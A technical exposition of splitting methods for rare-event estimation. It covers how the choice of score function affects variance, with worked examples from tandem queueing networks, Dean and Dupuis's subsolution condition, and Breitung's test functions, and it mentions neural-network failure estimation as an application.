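# Score functions for estimating rare neural network failures by splitting

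## How splitting uses a score to reach rare failures

Splitting is a family of random-sampling methods for estimating the probability of very rare events. Physicists introduced it in the 1950s to study particle transmission and the shapes of polymer molecules. Engineers later adopted it, under the name subset simulation, to estimate how likely a tall building or bridge is to fail in an earthquake. Chemists use it to simulate molecular reactions, and machine-learning researchers now use it to estimate how often a neural network fails.

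Every version of splitting needs a score, a function that assigns each sample a number for how close it is to failure. The method discards the samples with low scores, copies those with high scores, varies the copies, and repeats until the population reaches failure. Depending on the field, the score is also called an importance function, performance function, limit state function or reaction coordinate.

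### What plain sampling costs

The simplest way to estimate a failure probability p is to draw N independent inputs and compute the fraction that fail. This estimate is correct on average, and its relative error (its typical error divided by p) is √((1 − p)/(Np)), or about 1/√(Np) when p is small. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100/p samples, enough to see about 100 failures. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (Zuev, 2015) gives the example of p = 10⁻⁴, which requires a million samples. At p = 10⁻⁶ the number rises to 100 million, and each sample requires a run of the system under test.

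Some failures are very rare. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies the chance that a small language model ranks a particular token (a word or piece of a word) first, for tokens where this happens with probability between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. At 10⁻⁹, plain sampling would need 100 billion runs to produce about 100 occurrences.

### The product formula and the adaptive algorithm

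Splitting uses the fact that a rare event can be the last in a chain of events, each fairly likely once the previous one has happened. Zuev introduces this idea with coin flips. The probability of getting twenty heads in twenty flips is about one in a million, but the probability of each head, given the heads before it, is one half.

For a general system the score supplies the chain. Let X be a random input and s(X) its score, and let the failure event be the set of inputs with a score of zero or more. Choose increasing levels L₁, L₂ and so on up to L_K = 0. Then

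P(s(X) ≥ 0) = P(s(X) ≥ L₁) × P(s(X) ≥ L₂ | s(X) ≥ L₁) × … × P(s(X) ≥ 0 | s(X) ≥ L_{K−1}).

The points that score at or above a level form its level set. Each level set lies inside the one before, and the last is the failure event. If the levels are close together, the conditional probability of each set given the one before is large enough to estimate from a modest sample.

Where should the levels go? Bréhier (2015), in *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm*, recalls that for a fixed number of levels the variance is smallest when all the factors are equal. Nobody knows in advance which levels achieve this, so the adaptive version of splitting reads them off the samples as it goes. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, brought this version to neural networks. The samples in the population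 are its particles, and a run proceeds as follows:

1. Draw N particles from the input distribution and score them.
2. Sort the particles by score. Set the next level at the score that cuts off the top 10%, or at zero if that score is already above zero.
3. Multiply the running estimate by the fraction of particles at or above the level.
4. Discard the particles below the level and refill the population to N by copying survivors at random.
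5. Move every particle around inside the current level set, so that copies of the same survivor differ again.
6. Return to step 2, with fresh scores, until the level reaches zero.

Step 5 uses a Markov chain as the conditional sampler. In Webb and colleagues' version, the chain proposes a small random change to the particle. It rejects the change if the new score falls below the level, and otherwise accepts it with a probability that depends on how likely the new point is under the input distribution. After enough steps, the particle's position depends little on where it started, and the population approximates a fresh sample from the level set.

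If the true failure probability is zero, the levels keep rising without ever reaching the threshold. Webb and colleagues therefore stop and report zero once the running estimate, which can only fall, drops below a chosen minimum.

### A worked example

With p = 10⁻⁶, a kept fraction of 10% and 10,000 particles, the run passes through about six levels, because 0.1⁶ = 10⁻⁶. The first five factors are exactly 0.1 by construction. The randomness in the estimate comes from where the levels fall, which affects the end of the run: either the final fraction is somewhat more than 0.1 or the run needs a short seventh level.

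Suppose first that the conditional sampler is perfect, so that every level begins with 10,000 independent draws from the current level set. Estimating a probability of 0.1 from N independent draws has a relative variance (the square of the relative error) of (1 − 0.1)/(0.1 × N) = 9/N. To a first approximation, the relative variances of independent factors add, so six levels give 54/N. With N = 10,000, that is a relative variance of 0.0054 and a relative error of about 7%. Walter (2014), in *Moving Particles*, gives the general formula for a kept fraction p₀ as the number of levels, log p / log p₀, times (1 − p₀)/(N p₀). The formula comes from splitting with fixed levels, but Cérou and Guyader (2014), in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, proved that for large N, adaptive levels give the same variance as fixed levels in the best positions.

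Plain sampling would need about 185 million samples for the same 7%. The splitting run uses six populations of 10,000, or 60,000 samples, which is about three thousand times fewer, but a real sampler needs many score evaluations to produce each sample. With 1,000 sampler steps per particle per level and one score evaluation per step, the run needs 10,000 × 1,000 × 6 = 60 million evaluations, about a third as many as plain sampling.

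Splitting regains its advantage for rarer events, because the number of evaluations it needs grows with the number of levels, while the number plain sampling needs grows with 1/p. At p = 10⁻⁹, the same settings give nine levels and a relative error of 9% with 90 million evaluations. Plain sampling would need more than 120 billion for the same error.

Webb and colleagues used these settings on a small network with six inputs that classifies pairs of car trajectories as colliding or not. They tested 500 properties, 172 of which have at least one violating input. Splitting found a violating input for all 172, in runs of about three seconds. Plain sampling with 10 billion samples took about three minutes per property and missed the eight with the rarest violations. When splitting kept 10% of the samples at each level, 100 sampler steps did nearly as well as 1,000 on this network, but larger inputs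 such as images needed more steps.

A larger kept fraction lowers the ideal variance. At the limit, each iteration replaces only the worst particle, and the relative variance falls to −log p / N (with natural logarithms). In the example, this is 13.8/N, or an error of 3.7% with 10,000 particles. Walter notes that this version is the most efficient in total computation but prevents the particles from moving in parallel. Webb and colleagues found that keeping too many particles biased the estimate when the sampler was imperfect, and they settled on keeping 10%.

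### What the algorithm needs from a score

The one strict requirement for a score is that every failing input scores at or above the final threshold and every other input scores below it. This is easy to satisfy for an image classifier, which computes one number per class, the logit, and picks the class with the largest. The margin, defined as the largest logit among the other classes minus the logit of the correct class, is zero or more exactly when another class ties or beats the correct one.

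Other failures have no such formula. If a score's threshold flags three inputs in a million but only one in a million fails, splitting converges on three in a million, and adding particles reduces the variance of the estimate without correcting this error. The risk is greatest when the score is a trained model. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) argues that a learned score for language models would have to separate failing from harmless outputs correctly across the whole space of token sequences, so training it is itself a difficult rare-event problem.

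A score can meet the requirement without being useful. A function equal to 1 on failures and 0 elsewhere identifies failures exactly, but it gives every harmless input the same score, so splitting has no intermediate levels to use in reaching the failures.

During a run, the algorithm uses only the order of the scores. It compares scores when it sorts the particles, when it checks them against the level, and when the sampler tests whether a proposed point is still inside the level set. Replacing the score s with h(s), where h is any strictly increasing function, and moving the failure threshold from 0 to h(0) leaves every comparison unchanged, so the same random numbers produce the same run. The probability that a classifier assigns to a class and the log-odds of that probability are therefore equivalent scores for splitting. For the same reason, stretching a score near the threshold or taking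 its logarithm does not help.

Transforming the score can still have small effects. Some implementations do arithmetic on scores, such as Zuev's, which puts each level halfway between the last kept score and the first discarded one. A nonlinear transformation shifts that midpoint slightly. Rounding also matters, since a computer may store many probabilities close to 1 as exactly 1 while their log-odds stay distinct. A change of scale would also affect a sampler that steered by the gradient of the score. Parulekar and Liu's gradient-based sampler avoids this because it follows the gradient of the input density and uses the score only to check it against the level.

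### Input problems: the score matters through the sampler

The effect of a score on the accuracy of the estimate depends on the kind of problem. In an input problem, one random input is drawn and scored, such as an image with random noise added before classification. In a path problem, a random process unfolds step by step, such as a queue filling up or a molecule changing shape, and the simulation can branch partway through. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, call these the static and the dynamic setting. A language model's response can be treated either way, by scoring the finished text or by splitting while the model is still writing.

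For input problems, the choice of score does not affect the variance of the estimate if the conditional sampler is perfect and the score has a continuous distribution, so that no single value has positive probability. The variance then depends on p, the number of particles and the kept fraction.

The proof by Bréhier and colleagues uses the fact that a splitting run depends only on how the score orders the particles. Define a new score Λ(x) = −log P(s(X) > s(x)), the negative logarithm of the chance that a random input scores higher than x. This score keeps the particles in the same order, so a run on Λ is the same as a run on s. For any continuous score s, Λ(X) has an exponential distribution with mean 1. On this scale, the boundary of the top 10% is always at 2.3, and the failure threshold is at −log p, which is 13.8 for p = 10⁻⁶. A run with any continuous score is therefore equivalent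 to a run on an exponential random variable with a threshold of −log p, so the whole distribution of the estimate is the same for every such score, including its average, which equals p.

Suppose that failing inputs get scores above zero and every other input gets a negative score from a hash function, which scrambles the input into an effectively random value. Even this absurd score would give a 7% error in the worked example if the sampler could draw independent points from each level set. But the fifth level set would consist of the failures, with probability 10⁻⁶, and a scatter of unrelated inputs with nine times that probability. Almost any small step from one of those unrelated inputs lands outside the set, so a real sampler rejects it. The copies stay where they are, and the run reaches the failures only by luck.

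In input problems, a poor score can trap particles in whichever region the early levels favoured, because its level sets may break into separate islands or narrow into passages that small random steps rarely get through. Cérou and Guyader show that the relative variance with a real sampler equals the ideal value plus an extra term for each level, which measures how much a particle's chance of reaching failure still depends on its position at that level. A perfect sampler erases that dependence, so the extra terms vanish. More sampler steps bring a real sampler closer to this ideal, so extra computation can compensate for a poor score up to a point, but not for a hash-like one.

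### Path problems: the score matters directly

In a path problem, simulating the random process takes the place of the sampler. *On the Asymptotic Normality of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (Cérou, Delyon and colleagues, 2018) analyses a version in which each particle is a whole trajectory that ends either in failure or in a safe set. A trajectory's score is the highest value that the score function reaches along it. At each iteration the algorithm deletes the trajectory with the lowest score, picks another at random, copies it up to the moment when it first exceeded the deleted trajectory's score, and simulates the rest afresh. If all N trajectories have reached failure after J iterations, the estimated failure probability is (1 − 1/N)^J.

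The copy starts from the state in which the original crossed the level. A state's hitting probability is the chance that a process in that state will end in failure, and two states with the same score can have very different hitting probabilities. When they do, the estimate depends on which of them the algorithm happened to copy. The variance formula of Cérou and colleagues is the ideal variance plus a term that sums, over all levels, how much the hitting probability varies among the states where trajectories first cross each level.

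Splitting reaches its ideal variance, −p² log p / N, if all states with equal scores have equal hitting probabilities, as they do when the score is the hitting probability itself. At the other extreme, every crossing state leads to either certain failure or certain safety, and the score does not distinguish between the two. Cérou and colleagues use this case to show that the variance is at most 2p(1 − p)/N, twice that of plain sampling with N trajectories. For p = 10⁻⁶ and N = 10,000, the relative error can therefore be anywhere from 3.7% to about 1,400%.

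These limits hold for large N and for processes with continuous trajectories. The estimate is correct on average for any score that fits the method, but a single run is unreliable when the relative error is 1,400%. In one dimension, a score that increases strictly along the line avoids this problem because each level corresponds to a single state, so the variance is the ideal one. Good and bad positions can share the same score only in two or more dimensions.

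### Ties

Particles tie when they have exactly the same score, so the score cannot rank them. The assumption of a continuous score distribution rules out ties between independent draws, but real runs still produce them. A copied particle ties with its original whenever the sampler rejects every proposed move, and a score with only a few possible values, such as a grade from 1 to 10, produces ties from the first level on.

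Tied scores cause problems in step 2 of the algorithm. Webb and colleagues point out that each factor before the last equals the kept fraction if all scores are distinct. If 3,000 of 10,000 particles share the highest score, the top 10% has no clear boundary. A rule that keeps every particle at or above the level keeps all 3,000, and the factor becomes 0.3. If all 10,000 share one score, the rule discards none and the level stops rising.

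Cérou and Guyader break ties by giving each particle a random number and ranking tied particles by that number. In their setting, ties come only from copying and are too few to affect the variance in large populations. A coarse score is a harder case because most of the ranking then comes from the random numbers, which carry no information about which particles are closer to failure. Bréhier and colleagues show that the score distribution needs to be continuous only below the failure threshold, so ties among particles that have already failed are harmless.

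## A two-queue network: the best possible score and the cost of a poor one

For a small queueing network, one can compute the best score exactly and compare it with the obvious choice. Garvels, van Ommeren and Kroese (2002) did this in *On the importance function in splitting simulation* for a two-node tandem queue, meaning two waiting lines in series. Customers join the first queue at random times. A server serves them one at a time and sends them to the second queue, where another server serves them before they leave. Service times are also random. The first queue holds a limited number of customers, and the second has no limit.

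The rare event is that the second queue grows to n customers before it empties. Customers arrive at an average rate of 1 and the second server works at a rate of 3, so the event becomes about three times rarer each time n increases by 1. For n = 50, the probability is between 10⁻²⁶ and 2 × 10⁻²⁴, depending on the speed of the first server. For n = 100, it can be as low as 2 × 10⁻⁵². Plain sampling would need about 10²⁸ runs to estimate a probability of 10⁻²⁶ with a relative error of 10%.

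### Why the length of the second queue is a poor score

The natural score is the number of customers in the second queue, because overflow occurs exactly when this number reaches n. But this score leaves out the first queue, which strongly affects the chance of overflow.

Suppose the first server works at a rate of 2, slower than the second server's rate of 3. Overflow then usually happens in two phases. The first queue builds up while the second stays short, and then the first queue drains into the second until the second overflows. A long first queue makes overflow more likely because it keeps the first server busy, so customers reach the second queue at a rate of 2, compared with the arrival rate of 1 when the first queue is empty. Overflow is still unlikely, because the second server works faster than either rate.

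The natural score hardly changes during the first phase, so splitting makes no extra copies of the particles that are building up a long first queue, even though these are the most likely to produce an overflow later.

This score also leads the algorithm to copy the wrong particles. L'Ecuyer, Demers and Tuffin (2006), in *Splitting for Rare-Event Simulation*, explain why for a version of the problem in which a run ends when both queues are empty. Consider a particle whose second queue is one customer short of the next level. It crosses the level only when the first server finishes with a customer and passes it on, so the algorithm copies the particle just after its first queue has become one customer shorter. Over many levels, the population fills up with particles whose first queue is short, and these are very likely to empty before they overflow. L'Ecuyer and colleagues warn that when the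 first server is the slower one, splitting on this score can have a larger variance than not splitting at all.

### The variance of one stage

*A Comparison of RESTART Implementations* (Garvels and Kroese, 1998), named after a variant of splitting from telecommunications research, derives a formula that shows the damage for a single stage of splitting. Suppose r particles have reached a level, each in its own entry state, and the algorithm starts R copies from each one. The estimate for this stage is the fraction of the rR copies that reach the next level.

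Let q(S) be the chance of success from entry state S. Let q be the average of q(S) over the entry states that particles can arrive in, and let V be its variance. For one entry state, the number of successes Y has a binomial distribution with mean R q(S) and variance R q(S)(1 − q(S)). The total variance of Y is the average of this conditional variance plus the variance of the conditional mean. Since the average of q(S)² is q² + V,

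Var(Y) = R(q − q² − V) + R²V = R[q(1 − q) + (R − 1)V].

The estimate adds up r independent counts like Y and divides by rR, so its variance is

[q(1 − q) + (R − 1)V] / (rR).

The term q(1 − q) is ordinary sampling noise, and more copies reduce its contribution. The term with V comes from differences between entry states. As R grows, its contribution approaches V/r, a limit that only more entry states can lower.

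To illustrate the size of this effect, suppose 1% of entry states have a long first queue and succeed with probability 0.8, while the other 99% succeed with probability 0.002. The average q is then about 0.01 and V is about 0.0063. With 100 entry states and 100 copies of each, the relative error of the stage is about 80%. If every entry state succeeded with probability 0.01, the same 10,000 copies would give an error of 10%. There is also a 37% chance that none of the 100 entry states has a long first queue, in which case the estimate is near 0.002, five times too low, and the run gives no sign of the error.

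The formula assumes every entry state gets the same number of copies. Garvels and Kroese show that choosing the states to copy at random, as the adaptive algorithm does, adds (1 − 1/r)V inside the brackets, so equal copying is always slightly better. V has the same role under both rules.

Lagnoux and Lezaud (2018), in *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities*, extend the analysis to any number of levels. In their analysis, the relative variance is the sum of two parts. The first depends on how much the hitting probability varies among the entry states of each level. The second depends on the number and positions of the levels and on the number of copies, and it remains when the first part is zero.

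### The best score and its logarithmic form

The score decides which states lie on the boundary of each level, so it determines V. If the levels are placed so that q stays the same, changing the score can affect only V in the one-stage formula. The best score makes V zero, which means every state on a boundary has the same chance of reaching the next level.

Garvels and colleagues extend this rule to many levels by induction. If all states on each boundary have the same chance of reaching the next one, then they also have the same chance of reaching failure, because that chance is the product of the chances for the remaining stages. The best score must therefore be an increasing function of this hitting probability. The adaptive algorithm reaches its ideal variance under the same condition.

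Let u(x) be the hitting probability from state x, and let p be its value at the starting state, which is the probability the run is meant to estimate. Garvels and colleagues choose the increasing function of u that puts the levels at the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on up to m, with the same chance of success at each stage. More levels make each stage easier but leave less of a fixed computing budget for each. Garvels and Kroese had already worked out that, for small p, the best compromise is a chance of e⁻², or about 13.5%, per stage. The number of levels is then m = −ln(p)/2, which is about 30 for p = 10⁻²⁶.

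From level i there are m − i stages left, so u(x) must equal e^(−2(m − i)) on that level. Solving for i gives the score

½ ln(u(x)/p).

The score equals 0 at the starting state and m at overflow. The logarithm only makes the fixed levels evenly spaced. The adaptive algorithm uses only the order of the scores, so it would behave the same with u(x).

Even this score is imperfect in practice. Customers come in whole numbers, so u(x) jumps from one state to the next and a particle can land slightly above a level. Garvels and colleagues attribute part of the remaining variation in their results to this effect. Finding the best way to group the states into levels is a hard optimisation problem.

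The larger difficulty is that the best score at any state depends on u(x), and u at the starting state is p, the quantity being estimated. If we could compute the score everywhere, we wouldn't need to simulate. A state of the two-queue network is just a pair of numbers, and Garvels and colleagues could calculate u(x) for every pair. They used the result to measure how much worse a poor score performs. The boundaries of the best levels slope, so a particle with a long first queue reaches a given level with fewer customers in the second queue. The boundaries of the natural score depend only on the second queue.

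### Estimating the score by running the network backwards

When a network is too large to calculate u(x) exactly, Garvels and colleagues estimate it by simulating backwards in time from overflow, because forward runs almost never reach overflow.

The method needs the stationary distribution π, the share of time that the network spends in each state over the long run. If the network moves from state i to state j with probability P(i, j), the backward process moves from j to i with probability π(i)P(i, j)/π(j). Any path from a state x to an overflow state y then satisfies

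probability of the forward path = probability of the backward path × π(y)/π(x),

because the factors of π for the states in between cancel. A backward run that starts in y and passes through x therefore provides evidence about u(x), once it is weighted by π(y)/π(x). The algorithm runs many backward paths, stops each when it reaches the safe set, and averages the weights for each state they visit.

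The backward runs should start from the states in which real overflows occur, in the right proportions, but nobody knows these proportions beforehand. Garvels and colleagues use the stationary distribution along the edge of the overflow set instead. They also suggest running an inefficient splitting simulation first and starting the backward runs from the few overflows it produces.

The substitution biases the estimates of u(x) by an unknown amount, so Garvels and colleagues do not use them to estimate p. But a rough estimate of u(x) can be a good score, because an error in the score affects only the variance of the estimate from the splitting run that follows.

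L'Ecuyer and colleagues think the method is of limited use for large, complicated models. It requires a stationary distribution, and even many backward runs visit only a small part of a large state space. Other approaches learn the hitting probability from forward runs.

### How much the poor score costs

Garvels and colleagues compared the three scores on nine versions of the problem. They measured efficiency by multiplying the running time in seconds by the squared relative error. This product stays roughly constant as a run gets longer, because quadrupling the running time halves the relative error. A score whose product is ten times smaller reaches the same accuracy in a tenth of the time.

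In the table below, each cell for a score shows the relative error followed by the time-variance product. Each gain is the time-variance product for the natural score divided by that for the exact or the estimated score.

| First server's rate | n | Natural score | Exact best score | Estimated best score | Gain, exact | Gain, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 20%; 2,800 | 3.0%; 6.0 | 2.7%; 15 | 470 | 190 |
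| 2 | 75 | 15%; 2,700 | 3.2%; 12 | 11%; 400 | 230 | 7 |
| 2 | 100 | 39%; 35,000 | 5.6%; 51 | 10%; 500 | 690 | 70 |
| 3 | 50 | 4.0%; 150 | 1.6%; 1.3 | 1.1%; 2.7 | 120 | 56 |
| 3 | 75 | 35%; 23,000 | 2.0%; 2.5 | 2.4%; 20 | 9,200 | 1,200 |
| 3 | 100 | 10%; 1,900 | 2.9%; 6.0 | 6.2%; 140 | 320 | 14 |
| 4 | 50 | 2.7%; 21 | 1.1%; 0.35 | 0.55%; 0.64 | 60 | 33 |
| 4 | 75 | 8.4%; 450 | 1.4%; 1.0 | 1.3%; 7.8 | 450 | 58 |
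| 4 | 100 | 4.0%; 78 | 2.0%; 2.4 | 2.1%; 11 | 33 | 7 |

In the first row, reaching a relative error of 10% on the computers of the time takes about 10 minutes with the exact score, 25 minutes with the estimated score, and more than three days with the natural score.

Across the nine versions, the exact score is between 33 and 9,200 times as efficient as the natural score, with a median of about 320. The estimated score is between 7 and 1,200 times as efficient as the natural score, with a median of 56. The exact score is 2 to 33 times as efficient as the estimated score, and this ratio is smallest at n = 50.

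The individual gains are less reliable than the overall pattern because the errors reported for the natural score are themselves rough estimates. When the first server's rate is 3, the natural score has a reported error of 35% at n = 75 but only 10% at n = 100, although the event at n = 100 is about a trillion times rarer. A few lucky particles can dominate such an estimate. Both the estimate and its reported error jump when these particles appear, so a run without them looks more precise than it is.

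The last row of the table shows the same problem. The natural score gave 2.17 × 10⁻⁴⁸ with a reported error of 4%, and the exact score gave 2.49 × 10⁻⁴⁸ with a reported error of 2%. The natural estimate is 13% lower, more than three times its reported error, so the true gain is probably larger than 33.

The natural score's inefficiency may come partly from the way Garvels and colleagues copied particles. To save memory, they gave every particle a fixed number of copies at each level, so the population could grow or shrink. In 1998, Garvels and Kroese had compared this rule with one that fixes the total number of runs per stage. They used the natural score on a similar network with a slow first server, where the overflow probability was 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸. The rule with a fixed total was about 27 times as efficient, and its estimate was within 1% of the exact value. It had a million runs in each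 stage, enough to include many of the rarer and more promising entry states. A poor score may therefore reduce efficiency less than the table suggests when the population size is constant, as in the adaptive algorithm.

Garvels and colleagues also tried importance sampling, which changes the arrival and service rates so that overflow becomes common and then corrects the estimate for the change. It was more efficient than splitting, even when splitting used the exact score. But choosing good rates requires much the same knowledge of how overflow happens as choosing a good score.

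A score that accounts even roughly for the first queue can improve on the natural score, which is the length of the second queue. L'Ecuyer and colleagues tested three scores on a network whose first server works at a rate of 4 and second at a rate of 2, with overflow at 30 customers. The first was the natural score, the second used the smallest number of arrivals and transfers that could still lead to overflow, and the third was a modified total of both queues. The second and third had significantly lower variance than the natural score, even though the second server was the bottleneck. The second score reduced the variance per particle from 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ with plain sampling to 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶.

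### Three queues in series

Garvels and colleagues then added a third queue and estimated the probability that it overflows. The exact score was too difficult to calculate for this network, so they compared the natural score, the length of the third queue, with a score from backward simulation. A state consists of three numbers instead of two, so the same number of backward runs leaves fewer visits to each state and noisier estimates of u(x). The noise makes a particle's score jump erratically as it moves between neighbouring states, which can bias the result, so Garvels and colleagues smoothed the estimates.

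At n = 10, where the overflow probability is 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, the estimated score was 8 times as efficient as the natural one. At n = 20, where the probability is 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, it was about 370 times as efficient, with a relative error of 2%, compared with 16% for the natural score. Garvels and colleagues regard the natural result at n = 20 as unreliable, so the figure of 370 is only a rough guide. The results for n = 15 imply that the estimated score was about 80 times as efficient, but both scores have exactly the same estimate and relative error in that row, which may be a printing mistake.

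### How steeply a score can rise

*Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* (Dean and Dupuis, 2007) gives a condition, weaker than matching the exact hitting probability, that a score must meet for splitting to remain workable as the event becomes rarer. The analysis covers splitting with fixed levels and a fixed average number of copies, R, at each crossing.

In these problems, the probability of the rare event shrinks exponentially with a size n, such as the number of customers that counts as an overflow. If we measure queue lengths as fractions of n, then for large n the chance that the process travels from state x to state y before reaching the safe set is roughly e^(−nJ(x, y)). J(x, y) is larger for harder trips and near zero for easy ones.

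Let s be a score that reaches zero at failure, and let its levels lie Δ/n apart. Define S(x) = s(x) × ln(R)/Δ, a multiple of the score that accounts for how much copying takes place. The condition is that for all states x and y outside the failure and safe sets,

S(y) − S(x) ≤ J(x, y).

Dean and Dupuis write the score with the opposite sign, so it decreases towards failure, and call a function that meets the condition a subsolution. The name comes from the theory of differential equations, where a subsolution satisfies an inequality instead of the full equation.

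The condition compares the copies that a particle gains on a trip with the difficulty of making the trip. On the way from x to y, a particle crosses n(s(y) − s(x))/Δ levels. If no copies were lost, it would have about e^(n(S(y) − S(x))) descendants by the end, but only a fraction e^(−nJ(x, y)) of them complete the trip. The expected number of descendants at y is therefore about

e^(n[S(y) − S(x) − J(x, y)]).

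If the score rises too steeply between x and y, the expression in brackets is positive and the number of descendants grows exponentially with n. If x is the starting state, this makes the whole simulation unmanageable. Dean and Dupuis prove that the total number of particles grows more slowly than any exponential if the condition holds, and exponentially if the score violates the condition on a trip from the starting state.

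A score can also be too flat. Suppose the failure probability is about e^(−nW), and let T be the total rise in S from the starting state to failure. When the condition holds, the relative variance of one run grows roughly like e^(n(W − T)). If T is zero, there is no splitting, and the variance is that of plain sampling. The condition also keeps T from exceeding W, so a score with T = W has the best possible rate. The hitting probability achieves this rate, but so do much simpler functions.

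Dean and Dupuis illustrate this with a two-queue network that fails when both queues have at least n customers at the same time. Earlier researchers had found that a score based on the shorter queue performs very badly, even though failure occurs when that queue reaches n. Dean and Dupuis show that this score is not a subsolution. When the first queue is much longer than the second, each customer who moves from the first to the second raises the score as much as if both queues had grown, but such a move is much more likely than growth in both queues.

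The replacement score is a weighted sum of the two queue lengths, where each customer's weight is the logarithm of the ratio of the server's rate to the arrival rate. With servers at rates 3 and 2 and arrivals at rate 1, a customer in the first queue adds ln 3 and a customer in the second adds ln 2. This score is a subsolution and has the best possible rate. At n = 30, where the failure probability is 2.64 × 10⁻²³, 20,000 runs took 639 seconds and gave an estimate of 2.66 × 10⁻²³ with a standard error of about 2%.

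The number of particles can still grow, though not exponentially. In the n = 30 experiment, the peak population averaged 81, and the largest was 3,130. Dean and Dupuis suggest making the score slightly flatter to limit this growth. When they multiplied it by 0.95, the average peak fell to 19, the largest to 477, and the computing time to 98 seconds. The standard error rose to about 5%, so the two versions were about equally efficient after accounting for running time.

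*Analysis of a Splitting Estimator for Rare Event Probabilities in Jackson Networks* (Blanchet, Leder and Shi, 2010) proves a sharper guarantee for Jackson networks, a standard class of queueing models that includes tandem queues with unlimited room. When splitting uses a subsolution, the number of evaluations needed for a given relative accuracy grows at most in proportion to n^(2β + 1), where β is the number of bottleneck queues. With a single bottleneck, doubling n multiplies this bound by eight. The number of runs plain sampling needs grows exponentially with n.

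The adaptive algorithm keeps its population constant, so a steep score cannot make the number of particles explode, and stretching the whole score has no effect. But if the score rises too steeply along one route, particles there can displace particles on better routes, and repeated runs can then give similar but wrong estimates.

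## Test functions that lead splitting to the wrong failures

In an input problem, a score can send nearly every particle to a failure region that holds only a small share of the failure probability. *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (Breitung, 2017) collects simple two-variable functions that have this effect on subset simulation, the engineering form of splitting.

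### One variable, two failure regions

Suppose X is a standard normal variable and a failure occurs when X ≥ 4.5 or X ≤ −4. The right-hand region has a probability of 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ and the left-hand region 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, so 90% of the total failure probability of 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ lies on the left.

Failure begins at a score of 1, and the score depends on x as follows:

- Above 0, the score is x/4.5.
- From 0 down to −3.5, the score is 0.
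- Below −3.5, the score rises linearly and reaches 1 at −4.

This score identifies failures exactly, as splitting requires. It rises steadily toward the right-hand region, but toward the left-hand region it stays flat until −3.5 and then climbs steeply.

If splitting starts with 1,000 particles and keeps the top 10%, the first level is at a score of about 0.285. An input reaches that score if x is above about 1.28 or below about −3.64. The lower region has a probability of only 1.35 × 10⁻⁴, so an average of 0.135 particles start there. The chance that none do is e^(−0.135), or about 87%.

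In those runs all 100 survivors are on the right. The conditional sampler moves particles in small steps, and it rejects every small step towards the left because the step lands on an input below the level. Reaching the left in a single jump would require a move of almost five standard deviations. At the second level the gap is six standard deviations, and the run ends with every particle above 4.5 and an estimate of about 3.4 × 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the true value.

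The runs that miss the left-hand region agree because each correctly estimates the probability of the right-hand region. With a perfect sampler on that side, their relative error is about 22%. Five independent runs have a 51% chance of all missing the left-hand region, and ten runs have a 26% chance. Ten estimates scattered by about 22% around 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ give no reason to suspect that the true value is ten times higher.

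The remaining 13% of runs usually begin with one particle on the left. That particle is 1% of the survivors, although the left-hand part makes up only 0.135% of the level set. About 63% of its copies then pass the second level, compared with 10% of the right-hand particles. By the end, the left-hand particles outnumber the right-hand ones, and the estimate is about seven times too high.

| Particles that start on the left | Share of runs | Typical estimate |
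|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 12% | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 or more | 0.8% | 4.7 × 10⁻⁴ or higher |

These estimates, weighted by how often they occur, average to the true value of 3.5 × 10⁻⁵, but hardly any run comes near it.

### Breitung's functions

Engineers usually work with a limit state function g, which is positive for safe inputs and zero or negative for failures, so the score is −g. In Breitung's examples, the inputs u₁ and u₂ are independent standard normal variables. Each run has 500 particles per level and keeps 10% of them.

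His simplest function is the smaller of two piecewise linear ones:

- g₁ = 0.85 − 0.1u₁ up to u₁ = 3.5, and 4 − u₁ beyond it.
- g₂ = 2.3 − u₂ up to u₂ = 2, and 0.5 − 0.1u₂ beyond it.

Failure occurs when u₁ ≥ 4 or u₂ ≥ 5. The region beyond u₁ = 4 holds 99% of the failure probability. But g₂ drops steeply as u₂ approaches 2, while g₁ falls slowly until u₁ = 3.5. Almost all of the level set with a probability of 1% therefore has u₂ above about 2.3. Only about 1% of it lies in the strip beyond u₁ = 3.73 that leads to the main failure region. The particles move up towards u₂ = 5, and a run that loses all its particles in the strip gives an estimate of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. The true value is 3.19 × 10⁻⁵, about 110 times higher.

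Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, repeated this example 10,000 times with 500 particles and a kept fraction of 20%. The average estimate was 3.23 × 10⁻⁵, almost exactly right, but most of the individual estimates were far too low. The root-mean-square error on a logarithmic scale was equivalent to a factor of 78.

In another of Breitung's examples, a system fails if u₁ ≥ 5 or u₂ ≤ −4. With g = min(5 − u₁, 4 + u₂), subset simulation gave about 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, which is close to the truth. Breitung then replaced 4 + u₂ with a logistic function of u₂ that crosses zero at the same point, so the failures stayed the same. With this change, Breitung reports that the particles went to u₁ = 5 and the estimate fell to 2.87 × 10⁻⁷.

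The logistic formula he prints, 1/(1 + e^(−2(u₂ + 4))) − 0.5, would not have this effect. It never exceeds 0.5, so wherever u₁ is below 4.5 it is the smaller of the two components and particles are ranked correctly by u₂. Multiplying it by 20 leaves the failure set unchanged and produces the behaviour he describes. The first level set then consists almost entirely of inputs with u₁ above 1.28, and a run with 500 particles has a 93% chance of starting with none near the more likely failures, where u₂ is below −4.

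When a score is the minimum of several components, applying an increasing function to only one of them changes how inputs near one failure region rank against inputs near another, although applying it to the whole score would leave the ranking unchanged. A system with several ways to fail therefore needs components on comparable scales, and the definition of failure does not determine those scales.

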